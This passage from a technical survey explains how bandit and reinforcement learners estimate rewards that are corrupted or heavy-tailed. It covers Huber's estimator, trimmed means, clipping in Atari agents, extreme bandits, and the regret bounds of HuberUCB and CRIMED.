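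Basu and colleagues observed these failures in simulated bandits. In one test, the three arms had true averages of 0.1, 0.95 and 1. The errors averaged 100 on the two worse arms and −1000 on the best one. Learners that used heavy-tail versions of Huber's estimator and median-of-means did well without corruption, but their regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds when 3% or 5% of rewards were corrupted. A learner with a fixed Huber threshold avoided this growth.

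### Skewed rewards

A fixed threshold also biases the estimate when the rewards include jackpots. If the true rewards are symmetric around their average, the median, the trimmed mean and Huber's estimator all approach that average as clean data accumulates. Jackpots make the distribution lopsided, so these methods approach a value other than the average.

Robust estimators can underestimate an arm's average reward even without very extreme values. Suppose an arm's rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10, and none are corrupted. With unlimited data, the median is 6.9. Huber's estimator with the usual threshold gives 8.3, and so does a trimmed mean that drops 10% at each end. A learner using any of these three would prefer an arm that always pays 9.

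For an arm with rare jackpots, the error can be almost as large as the average. Arm B from the previous section pays 10,000 once in a thousand tries and 0 otherwise, for an average of 10. Its median and median absolute deviation are both 0, so the usual Huber threshold is also 0 and Huber's estimator reduces to the median. With another threshold k, the estimate solves 0.999θ = 0.001k as long as the jackpot lies beyond the threshold, which gives 0.1 for k = 100. The estimate exceeds 1, the value of arm A, only when k is above 999. It reaches 10 only when k is 9,990, where the threshold no longer limits the jackpot.

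All of these estimates have the high breakdown points given above, but an estimate that stays near 0 for B is stable and wrong.

On clean data, the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) gives a similar bound for contaminated samples, which is 2σ/(½ − ε) when the variance is finite, or 5σ at ε = 0.1. But B has a standard deviation of 316, so both bounds are too wide for a learner to decide whether B is worth 10 or 0.

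Median-of-means reduces the bias, because averages of many rewards are less skewed than single rewards. In the exponential example, blocks of ten give 9.67 and blocks of a hundred give 9.97. But averaging also lowers the breakdown point, to about 5% for blocks of ten and 0.5% for blocks of a hundred.

B needs far larger blocks. With fewer than 693 rewards per block, the median block contains no jackpot, so the estimate is 0. At 693, the breakdown point is 0.07%, which is below the frequency of the jackpots. A trimmed mean has the same limitation, since it gives 0 unless it drops less than 0.1% of the rewards at each end. Errors as common as the jackpots could therefore break either method whenever it is set to give B a nonzero estimate.

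Skew also worsens the best error rate that median-of-means can achieve. For distributions with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, de Juan and Mazuelas show that the error of median-of-means under contamination is of order σε<sup>2/3</sup>, while a trimmed mean achieves about σε√log(1/ε). A rough calculation explains the exponent 2/3. With blocks of m rewards, skew moves the median of the block averages by about σ/m. Corrupted rewards affect a fraction of about εm of the blocks, and since the averages have a spread of σ/√m, this moves the median by about σε√m. The two shifts are equal when m is ε<sup>−2/3</sup>, and each is then about σε<sup>2/3</sup>. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 gives blocks of about 22 rewards and an error of 0.05σ, compared with 0.02σ for the trimmed mean. If the distribution is symmetric, the skew term disappears, and median-of-means achieves order σε.

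Extreme rewards are easiest to judge when an action's true reward never varies. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, point out that the median then recovers the true reward exactly, as long as most observed rewards are uncorrupted. In that case, an observed reward far above the median must be false. A learner could rely on this in a game with fixed scores, for example, but not when an action sometimes yields a real jackpot.

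### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold k in Huber's estimator preserves more real value but lets in more error. Basu and colleagues give bounds for both effects. With plenty of data, corrupting a fraction ε of the rewards shifts the estimate by roughly 2kε at most. Skew shifts it by at most 2σ²/k if the variance σ² is finite and k is above 3σ. The two bounds are equal at k = σ/√ε, where they add up to 4σ√ε, which is the best possible order for finite variance.

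With less data, ordinary bad luck matters more than corruption, and the threshold should be closer to the one for heavy tails. Leaving out constants, one formula covers both cases:

k ≈ σ / √(ε + log(1/α)/n).

The table gives this threshold in multiples of σ for 95% confidence.

| Number of rewards | ε = 0 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 50 | 9.9 |
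| 1,000,000 | 578 | 99 | 10 |

Without corruption, the threshold keeps growing. With corruption, it levels off at σ/√ε.

An arm that gives a jackpot J with a small probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation σ of about J√p, so J is about σ/√p. The jackpot is therefore below the threshold σ/√ε, and counts in full, when p is larger than ε. A learner can show that some of the jackpots are real under roughly the same condition. B's jackpot is about 32σ, so it counts in full at ε = 0.0001 with 10,000 rewards or more. At ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 3,160 and Huber's estimate for B is 3.2.

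The learner has to know σ, but it can't estimate σ from the rewards without first deciding whether B's jackpots are real. B has a standard deviation of 316 if they are real and 0 if they are all errors. The median absolute deviation ignores the jackpots as if they were errors, while the ordinary standard deviation counts them all as real.

#### Thresholds set by rank

A trimmed mean avoids this by setting its threshold by rank, so it needs ε and α but not σ. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, analyse a variant that works as follows:

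1. Split the sample at random into two halves of N rewards each.
2. Compute the share to cut at each end, 8ε + 12 log(4/α)/N.
3. Find the two values that cut off this share at the bottom and top of one half.
4. In the other half, replace anything beyond these two values with the nearer of them, and take the average.

They prove that with probability at least 1−α the error is at most a constant times σ(√ε + √(log(1/α)/N)). No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Oliveira and colleagues prove a similar result for the ordinary trimmed mean, which drops εn + log(4/α) rewards at each end, with εn rounded down and log(4/α) rounded up. Their result also covers true rewards with infinite variance. Both rules trim a share of the sample equal to a multiple of ε plus a multiple of log(4/α)/n, much like the terms under the square roots in the error bound.

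The constants make a large difference for jackpots. On the arm from the previous section, 5% of observed rewards are 10,000 and the rest are 0. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 rewards and 95% confidence, Oliveira and colleagues' rule drops 105 rewards at each end, which leaves 395 of the 500 jackpots and an estimate of 403. The rule with the split sample cuts about 9% at each end. Only 5% of the rewards are jackpots, so the upper cut-off and the estimate are both 0. The theorem allows an error of about three standard deviations here, or more than 6,000, so this estimate is consistent with it. The large constants make the proof work, but a designer who copied them would lose every jackpot on this arm.

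With ten rewards and ε = 0.1, even the milder rule would drop six rewards at each end, which is impossible. The trimmed mean of 10.25 is a reasonable estimate, but this theorem gives no 95% guarantee for it.

The designer has to supply both α and ε. To see why α matters, suppose a learner gets five jackpots in a thousand tries. That is typical of an arm with a jackpot rate of one in 200, but an arm with a rate of one in a thousand would also produce five about 0.3% of the time. The learner can ignore that possibility if it accepts a 5% risk of error, but not if it accepts only a one-in-a-million risk. Lugosi and Mendelson use a similar argument to prove that no single estimator has the best order of error at widely different confidence levels when nothing is known beyond finite variance.

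The guarantees hold as long as the value used for ε is an upper bound, but a cautious bound can make the estimator discard real jackpots. If the designer of the learner above used 0.05 instead of 0.01, Oliveira and colleagues' rule would drop 505 rewards at each end, including all 500 jackpots. Estimating ε from the data doesn't solve the problem. Basu and colleagues mention the common method of counting points that lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) outside that middle half. For the ten rewards, the middle half runs from 9 to 11, so anything above 14 counts as an error. The estimate of ε would be 0.1 whether or not the 1000 was real.

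Thresholds used in practice can differ a lot from those in the theory. Basu and colleagues' theorems require k to be at least 4σ, but their simulations used 0.1σ, σ and 1.5σ for three kinds of reward, and they noted that the lowest of these seemed to work better despite the theory. A designer can't check this without knowing the true rewards, as they did, and none of the three tests had rare jackpots like B's.

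Maity and Mitra add a second threshold, on the estimate itself. Their learner uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. It stores the rewards for each combination of situation and action and computes their trimmed mean. If the result lies outside a plausible range, the learner replaces it with 0. This is because the trimmed mean's guarantee can, rarely, fail, and one very bad estimate could spread to the values of other actions. The range narrows as data accumulates, and its width depends on ε and on bounds for the average and spread of the true rewards. When the designer does not know these bounds, Maity and Mitra replace them with a quantity that grows over time and eventually exceeds them.

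## What it costs to discard real extreme rewards

The simplest way to limit extreme rewards is *clipping*, which counts any reward above a threshold τ as τ. If X is the true reward, clipping removes X − τ whenever X exceeds τ, and nothing otherwise. The average loss per try is

E[(X − τ)₊],

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Dropping every reward above τ costs more. If the learner counts those tries as zero, it also loses the first τ of each large reward, and the average loss is

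E[(X − τ)₊] + τ·P(X > τ).

If the learner instead averages the rewards that are left, the loss is almost the same as long as few rewards exceed τ.

### A heavy-tailed example

If an arm's rewards follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the chance that a reward exceeds x is x<sup>−α</sup>, where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.2, the average reward is α/(α − 1) = 6, and only 0.4% of rewards exceed 100.

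Clipping at τ lowers the average reward by the area under x<sup>−α</sup> to the right of τ, which is τ<sup>1−α</sup>/(α − 1). For τ = 100 this is 1.99, or 33% of the average. Dropping the rewards above 100 instead of clipping them lowers the average by another 100 × 0.004 = 0.4, for a total loss of 40%. So the arm appears to be worth 4.01 with clipping and 3.61 with dropping.

Both losses shrink quickly as the tail gets lighter.

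| Tail index α | Average | Share of rewards above 100 | Lost by clipping at 100 | Lost by dropping above 100 | Lost by dropping the top 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 0.4% | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 2.5% |

Fewer rewards exceed 100 when the tail is lighter, and the last column corrects for this by always dropping the same share. Dropping the top share s of a Pareto distribution removes a fraction s<sup>1−1/α</sup> of the average, which has the same form as the unavoidable error ε<sup>1−1/k</sup> under a bound on the k-th moment.

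Raising the threshold τ does little to reduce the clipping loss when α is 1.2. The loss falls to 1% of the average only when τ reaches about 4 billion.

Clipping can also change which arm looks better. The Pareto arm pays 1 more per round on average than an arm that always pays 5. With clipping at 100, however, its mean appears to be 4.01, so the learner chooses the other arm and loses an average of 1 per round. More data makes the learner more confident in this wrong choice. In general, clipping reverses the order of two arms when it lowers the better arm's mean by more than it lowers the other's, and the difference exceeds the gap between their true means.

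### Robustness as insurance

*Rejection of Outliers* (Anscombe, 1960) compares a rule for discarding extreme readings to fire insurance. The premium is the increase in the estimate's variance when all readings are sound, and the protection is the reduction in error when some are not. Whether the rule is worth using also depends on how likely bad readings are. On normal data, Huber's estimator with the usual threshold is 95% as efficient as the mean, so its premium is about 5% more variance.

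Earlier writers had mostly judged such rules by how many readings they reject. In 1884, Wright proposed rejecting any reading more than 3.37 standard deviations from the average. For normal data this discards only about one reading in a thousand, and Wright concluded that it would do little damage. Anscombe considered rejection rates of incidental interest. The Pareto arm illustrates why, since dropping the largest one in a thousand of its rewards removes 32% of the average.

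The Pareto arm has infinite variance, so the premium for clipping its rewards can't be measured in variance. Anscombe allowed for other measures of loss, and the natural one for a learner is regret. Suppose a learner that clips at 100 must choose between an unfamiliar arm and one that always gives 5. If the unfamiliar arm is the Pareto arm and there are no errors, clipping adds 1 to the learner's regret per round. Now suppose the unfamiliar arm's true reward is always 4, but 1% of its observed rewards are errors of 10,000. Without clipping, its observed average is about 104, so the learner chooses it and loses 1 per round. With clipping, the average is 4.96, and the learner correctly chooses the arm that gives 5. The premium and the protection are equal here, so clipping is only worthwhile if the second situation is more likely than the first.

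Raising the threshold τ by one unit recovers about P(X > τ) of true reward per round, but it also lets corrupted rewards add as much as ε more. If one arm could lose its jackpots while errors inflate a rival, the best τ is roughly where P(X > τ) = ε. For the Pareto arm at ε = 0.01, the threshold is 46 and the loss is 39% of the average reward. Even at ε = 0.0001, where the threshold is about 2,150, the loss is 18%.

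Anscombe, like Hampel after him, made an exception for quantities that really vary. He wrote that for the output of a farm or factory, the mean yield is "inescapably what ought to be measured".

### When an extreme reward is worth checking

Anscombe expected an observer to check or repeat a suspicious reading where possible, and to consider rejecting it only if that could not be done. For a learner, whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

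- q, the probability that the reward is real
- V, the gain from acting on it if it is real
- L, the loss from acting on it if it is false
- c, the cost of a check, which for now always gives the right answer

Without a check, the learner can ignore the reward and gain nothing, or act on it and gain qV − (1 − q)L on average. With a check, it acts only if the reward is real and gains qV − c. The check is therefore worthwhile when

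c < min(qV, (1 − q)L).

The first term is the learner's average loss from ignoring the reward, and the second is what it could lose by acting on the reward without checking it.

In the example with ten rewards, staying with the original arm gains 89 per round if the 1000 is real and loses 10 per round if it is an error. With 1,000 rounds left, V is 89,000 and L is 10,000. If q, the probability that the 1000 is real, is 0.05, a check is worth up to 4,450, and if q is 0.5, it is worth up to 5,000. The value of a check peaks at about 9,000 when q is around 0.1, because acting on the reward and ignoring it then have the same expected value. Even at q = 0.001, a check is worthwhile if it gives up less than 89 in reward.

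If real rewards of this size occur with frequency p and false ones with frequency r, then q = p/(p + r). The designer has to estimate p and r, like ε, from something other than the rewards, such as earlier checks.

Checks also make mistakes. For example, checks on AI-written code can flag sound results. If a check passes a share a of errors and rejects a share b of real rewards, the gain from using it is (1 − b)qV − a(1 − q)L − c. The learner should use the check only if this gain is larger than both the gain from ignoring the reward and the gain from acting on it without checking.

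Trying the arm again is a slow way to check a rare jackpot. A jackpot with probability p takes 1/p tries on average to appear again, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear within that many, and it takes about 3/p tries to be 95% sure of seeing it. Arm B gives 10,000 once in a thousand tries on average and 0 otherwise, so these waits are 1,000 and 3,000 tries. Fifty tries without a second jackpot are almost no evidence that the first was an error, because this happens 95% of the time even if the jackpot is real. If B is worthless, 3,000 tries lose the 3,000 in reward that arm A would have given, since A always gives 1. A second 10,000 could also be a second error. It is better to find out what produced the first one if that loses less reward.

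### What clipping did to Atari agents

Clipping became standard in reinforcement learning as a way to handle rewards of different sizes, rather than false ones. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari video games with the same learning settings. Scores vary widely between games, and settings that work for rewards of 1 can fail for rewards of 1000, so DQN clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1. The games had no false rewards, so they show what a program loses when sound rewards are clipped.

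Because DQN clipped rewards, it could not distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, as Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. In Bowling, for example, knocking down one pin counted as much as knocking down all ten (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018, *Observe and Look Further*). In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but DQN counted it as 1, the same as eating a pellet. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that a learner with clipped rewards maximises how often it is rewarded rather than how much.

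Pop-Art is a method that replaces clipping. It tracks the mean and spread of the values the neural network has to predict, and rescales them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each time the scale changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in game points stay the same. In a test on 57 games with an improved version of DQN, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent. Across all the games, the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points of the gap between random and human play, while the mean difference was 34 percentage points, so a few games improved a great deal.

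In other games, the Pop-Art agent did worse than the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the fact that both agents only considered rewards within a dozen or so seconds. Pursuing large rewards can be a mistake even when they are real, if the learner doesn't account for what follows.

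Simply removing the clipping didn't work. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained on all 57 games with Pop-Art reached a median score of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. A comparison agent without Pop-Art reached about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without it.

#### Compressing large values

Pohlen and colleagues trained on raw rewards but compressed the values that the network learned, using a function that grows roughly like a square root for moderate values:

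h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

Their agent beat an average human in 40 of 42 games, though it also learned from recordings of an expert player. They proved that compression leaves the best strategy unchanged if the game is deterministic. With random rewards, it can change the ranking of actions, because the learner averages values after compressing them. For example, arm B's reward of 10,000 compresses to 199, but it comes in only one of every thousand tries, so the compressed average is 0.199. Arm A's reward of 1 compresses to 0.424, so the learner chooses A, although B's actual average reward is ten times as large.

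Even so, compression became the main way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Agent57* (2020) used compression and was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

DreamerV3, a program that learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, avoids the problem with B. Its network predicts probabilities for a set of bins that are spaced further and further apart, and the program averages the bins' original values, weighted by these probabilities (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). A correct prediction for B would put a probability of 0.001 on 10,000 and give the right average of 10. The size of a reward no longer determines the size of the learning step, but the reward still counts in full towards the estimate. Hafner and colleagues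 also report that Huber's loss, which limits the pull of large errors, made learning stagnate.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips Atari rewards during training, though it reports unclipped scores. One reason clipping has lasted, according to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), is that collecting many rewards of any size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. But reward scale is still a problem for simpler learners. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), a standard method scored 0.99 on a small game called Catch, but only 0.002 after all rewards were multiplied by 1,000. With Pop-Art, it scored 0.996 on the enlarged rewards.

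None of these methods tests whether a large reward is real. Pop-Art uses an ordinary mean and variance, so one huge erroneous reward would make all other rewards look tiny until the running estimates recovered.

### When only the best result counts

In some searches the average does not matter. A chemist who tests a thousand compounds may need only one that works. In the *extreme bandit* problem, a learner's score is the largest reward it finds. Suppose one arm always gives 5, and another gives 100 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, but over a thousand tries the second is almost certain to produce a 100. An ordinary bandit learner should therefore choose the first arm, while an extreme bandit learner should choose the second. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) explains that, more generally, the best arm is the one with the heaviest tail.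 Its method, inspired by median-of-means, splits an arm's rewards into batches, finds the maximum of each and compares arms by a quantile of those maxima, so one lucky draw affects only one batch.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, pursued this aim with a language model. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains the model on one open problem, such as writing the fastest program for a task, and keeps only the best solution. Ordinary training, which aims for a high average reward, is poorly suited to this goal. If the record is 2,000 microseconds, a program that takes 1,900 may need a breakthrough, yet it earns almost the same reward as one that ties the record.

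They therefore train on an *entropic objective*, log E[e<sup>βR</sup>], where R is an attempt's reward. This weights each attempt in proportion to e<sup>βR</sup>, so raising the reward by 1/β multiplies the weight by about 2.7. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that the objective divided by β approaches the average reward as β goes to 0 and the maximum reward as β goes to infinity.

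A fixed β was hard to choose because large values made training unstable early on, while small values gave almost no signal later, when improvements were small. TTT-Discover instead sets β separately for each group of 64 attempts, raising it until the weights' Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights reaches ln 2. Spreading all the weight evenly over half of the attempts would give the same divergence. If 63 attempts score the same and one scores higher, the best one gets about 31% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under equal weights, whether it is ahead by 1 or by 1,000. So the objective favours extreme rewards but, like Huber's ψ, limits the influence of any one of them.

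Each run made 25,600 attempts with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and cost around $500. The table compares the results with the best earlier results and with *best-of-N*, which draws the same number of attempts from the untrained model and keeps the best one.

| Task | Earlier best | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
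| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder programming contest 58 (higher is better) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
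| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set a record on six of these seven tasks. It also matched the best known results on two circle-packing problems, but it did not significantly beat the best human entry on a second chip-programming task.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the entropic objective. On the TriMul task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method reached 1,203 microseconds on their own timer. It reached 1,484 with a constant β, 1,986 with ordinary average-reward training, and 2,061 with no training. But when every attempt had to start from scratch instead of from an earlier good solution, the result was 5,274 even with the entropic objective. Reusing good solutions mattered more than the objective, at least on this task, though the comparison seems to rest on one run per variant.

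The method cannot itself tell a false score from a real one, and would give either 31% of the weight. It relies on separate checks that give a reward of 0 to any solution that fails them. These checks work very well for the mathematical problems, because anyone can verify a bound by evaluating the function that the model found. The other scores are less direct measures of what people ultimately want. The organisers of the TriMul competition confirmed that the winning program met the rules, but warned that its low-precision arithmetic could cause numerical problems in full workloads. The biologist who reviewed the cell-data result cautioned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight.

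Later experiments suggest that rewarding only the very best attempts can work worse than rewarding a wider range of good ones. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared reward rules on three tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result. A rule that rewarded only new records averaged 0.29, while one that gave full reward to attempts at or above the 70th percentile averaged 1.03. The second rule also penalised poor attempts, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. A plausible reason for the lower score is that new records are rare, so a model rewarded only for them has little to learn from between one record and the next.

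## Theorems on learners whose rewards are corrupted at random

A bandit learner chooses which arms to try and sees rewards only from those arms, whereas an estimator works on whatever rewards it receives. A bad estimate can therefore stop the learner from collecting the data that would correct it.

Suppose the true reward is always 10 from arm X and 20 from arm Y. The learner tries each arm once, then always chooses the one with the higher average. If the first reward from X is a false 1000, the learner keeps choosing X until further rewards of 10 bring its average below 20. This takes about a hundred tries, and the learner loses almost 1,000 in total. If instead the first reward from Y is a false 0, the learner never tries Y again and loses 10 in every later round. A robust estimator cannot help, because it has only one reward from Y.

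Bandit algorithms usually avoid this trap by being optimistic. An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) method adds a bonus to each arm's estimate and chooses the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks when the learner tries it and grows slowly otherwise, so every arm eventually gets another chance. If no rewards are corrupted, the number of times the learner tries a poor arm grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. An attacker can therefore keep a good arm looking poor by corrupting only those few tries. Agrawal and colleagues cite several papers in which corrupting about log T rewards, or fewer, makes the regret of standard methods grow in proportion to T.

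### HuberUCB

The HuberUCB algorithm of Basu and colleagues combines this optimism with Huber's estimator. It allows errors of any size under Huber contamination and requires only that the true rewards have finite variance. The designer has to supply ε and each arm's standard deviation σ. In every round t, the learner does the following:

1. For each arm, it computes Huber's estimate from the rewards so far, with a fixed threshold k of at least 4σ.
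2. It adds a bonus that covers bad luck, corruption and skew.
3. If an arm has had fewer than a certain number of tries, which grows with log t, it makes the bonus infinite.
4. It chooses the arm with the highest total and records the new reward.

The part of the bonus for bad luck shrinks roughly as √(log t/s), where s is the number of times the learner has tried the arm. The rest never goes away. After many tries the bonus approaches

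2kε/(p − ε) + 2σ²/k,

where p is the probability that a true reward lies within k/2 of its average. These are essentially the earlier bounds for corruption and skew, and the second disappears if the rewards are symmetric. With k = 4σ, finite variance guarantees that p is at least 3/4. At ε = 0.01 the two terms are then about 0.11σ and 0.5σ.

The third step is there because most of the rewards from an arm that has been tried only a few times may by chance be errors, and then no estimator can help. With k = 4σ, the rule requires about 77 tries of each arm by round 10,000 if ε is 0.01, and about 830 if ε is 0.1.

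#### The corrupted gap

Suppose two arms pay either 10 or 0. The better arm pays 10 in 60% of tries and the worse arm in 40%, so the gap Δ is 2 and both arms have a standard deviation σ of 4.9. Now suppose each reward is corrupted with probability ε = 1/6, and the learner sees 0 when the better arm's reward is corrupted and 10 when the worse arm's is. Both arms then show 10 in exactly half of all tries, so the learner cannot tell them apart.

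Basu and colleagues use pairs like this to prove a lower bound on regret. In their bound, a *corrupted gap* takes the place of the true one:

Δ(1−ε) − 2εσ.

The first term is smaller than Δ because only a share 1−ε of the rewards is true, and the second is the amount by which errors can pull the two averages together. The corrupted gap vanishes at

ε = Δ/(Δ + 2σ).

This is one third for a gap of σ and 4.8% for a gap of 0.1σ. In the example it is 17.0%, slightly above the one sixth at which the arms actually become identical. The formula's value is slightly too high because an error can move a reward by the full distance between the two outcomes, here 10, while the formula uses 2σ, which is only 9.8. Using the full distance gives Δ/(Δ + √(Δ² + 4σ²)), which is exactly one sixth in the example.

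Basu and colleagues summarise HuberUCB's regret in the same terms. Up to constants, an arm with a gap of at most σ adds

log T · Δσ²/(corrupted gap)²,

and an arm with a larger gap adds about σ log T. For Δ = σ, corruption at ε = 0.1 doubles the first expression, and at ε = 0.3 it multiplies it by 100. The dependence on time is mild, since going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises log T by only half.

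The theorem is weaker than this summary suggests. For symmetric rewards and k = 4σ, its version of the corrupted gap is Δ(p−ε) − 32σε. With Δ = σ and p = 3/4, this is positive only when ε is below 2.3%, compared with one third in the lower bound. The constants are also large. At ε = 0.01, the upper bound on tries of the poor arm is about 7,700 in 10,000 rounds, which guarantees little, but it becomes useful over a million rounds, where it is about 11,500.

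The theorem requires an even larger gap when rewards are skewed, because the estimates may then be biased. At ε = 0.01, the best threshold is about 7σ, and the theorem applies only to gaps above about 1.2σ. For small ε, the required gap is roughly 11σ√ε, the same order as the unavoidable error for rewards with finite variance. Arm B, which gives a reward of 10,000 once in a thousand tries, has a σ of 316 and beats arm A by an average of 9 per round. HuberUCB's guarantee would cover that choice only if the lead were above about 375.

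### CRIMED and the smallest gap a learner can resolve

CRIMED, an algorithm by Agrawal and colleagues, gets much closer to the limit by making a stronger assumption, that each arm's true rewards follow a normal distribution with a known σ. The errors can still be any size, and their distribution can change over time. CRIMED estimates each arm's true average with the median of its observed rewards.

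To find out how far errors can move that median, suppose that they all lie far above the true rewards. The true rewards make up a share 1−ε of the data, and half of all the data lies below the median, so a share 1/(2(1−ε)) of the true rewards must lie below it. The median is therefore too high by

b = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))),

with Φ⁻¹ as defined earlier. This is the worst case, and making the errors larger does not increase b. For a distribution that is symmetric with a single peak, no other estimate that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst-case bias.

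Errors can raise the poor arm's median by b and lower the best arm's by b, so the two medians can coincide whenever the gap is 2b or less. No other method can detect such a gap either, because 2b is also the largest difference in averages that corruption can hide between two normal distributions.

| ε | Share of true rewards below the median, at worst | Worst bias b | Smallest gap, 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
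| 0.1 | 55.6% | 0.14σ | 0.28σ |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 0.32σ | 0.64σ |
| 0.3 | 71.4% | 0.57σ | 1.13σ |

The definition and proof in the CRIMED paper give the same formula, but its list of contributions misprints it as 2Φ⁻¹(½(1−ε)), which would make the smallest gap negative for every positive ε.

Solving for ε instead gives the limit on how much corruption a learner can tolerate at a given gap. For normal arms, this limit is 1 − 1/(2Φ(Δ/(2σ))).

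| Gap | Corrupted gap reaches zero | Normal arms can look identical | HuberUCB's guarantee ends (symmetric rewards, k = 4σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 4.8% | 3.8% | 0.23% |
| 0.25σ | 11% | 9.0% | 0.58% |
| 0.5σ | 20% | 16% | 1.2% |
| σ | 33% | 28% | 2.3% |

At the 5–10% error rates that Hampel considered typical, a learner with normally distributed rewards can still detect a gap of half a standard deviation, but not a tenth of a standard deviation.

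#### How many tries a poor arm needs

Above the smallest gap, corruption makes learning slower. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any algorithm that does well on all problems of this kind must, in the long run and against the worst errors, try each poor arm at least

log T / D

times. D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that errors can produce between the observed rewards of the poor arm and those of an arm as good as the best one. For a gap of σ, their formula gives a D of 0.5 without corruption, 0.14 at ε = 0.1 and 0.024 at ε = 0.2. By round 10,000 this comes to about 18, 66 and 390 tries. Near ε = 0.28, D reaches zero and the bound becomes infinite.

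Corruption limits how much a large gap helps the learner. Without corruption, D is Δ²/(2σ²), so a single try can reveal a very bad arm. With corruption, any single bad reward might be an error, and D cannot exceed (1−2ε) log((1−ε)/ε). At ε = 0.1 this limit is 1.76, so by round 10,000 the learner has to try an arm about five times, even if each try loses a million in reward.

CRIMED adapts an earlier algorithm called IMED and works as follows:

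1. Try each arm a number of times that grows more slowly than log T.
2. Compute the medians and call the arm with the highest one the leader.
3. For every other arm, subtract 2b from its median and compute D between the result and the leader's median.
4. Give each of these arms the index N·D + log N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried it, and give the leader the index log N.
5. Choose the arm with the lowest index.

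The product N·D measures the evidence that an arm is worse than the leader, and the learner tries the arm again when this evidence is less than the logarithm of the number of times it has tried the leader. The subtraction in step 3 corrects for the worst case, in which errors have brought the two medians closer together by 2b. In the long run, CRIMED tries each poor arm (log T)/D times, which matches the lower bound exactly. This holds for every ε below one half, provided all gaps exceed 2b.

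Agrawal and colleagues think the results don't depend on the normal distribution and should extend at least to symmetric distributions with a single peak. They leave skewed rewards as an open problem, since the learner would then have to trade robustness against the distance between the median and the average, which for arm B is the arm's entire value.

### A fraction of the rewards or a fixed budget

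Both algorithms need the gap to be large enough because Huber's errors never stop. Suppose arm X always pays 10, but 2% of its observed rewards are errors of 1000. The observed average converges to 29.8, so a learner that uses averages prefers X to Y forever and earns 10 less per round than Y would pay.

Now suppose the errors must fit within a corruption budget C of 9,900, which allows ten false rewards of 1000. After 990 tries the average of X has fallen to 20, and the learner soon switches to Y, having lost about 9,900. A budget of C can keep an arm's average too high by Δ for at most C/Δ tries, and each of those tries loses Δ, so the total loss is about C whatever the gap. Errors that make a good arm look bad are harder to handle, because the learner must keep going back to arms it has nearly given up on. Agrawal and colleagues note that existing regret bounds for corruption budgets are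 also linear in C in this case.

Given enough rounds, a learner can resolve any gap if the corruption has a fixed budget, and the extra regret per round shrinks towards zero. If a fixed fraction of rewards is corrupted instead, some gaps stay unresolved and the regret may grow in proportion to time. A guarantee for budgets does not carry over to this case. If a share ε of rewards is off by an average of a, the total corruption C over T rounds is εaT, so an extra regret of C is also proportional to T.

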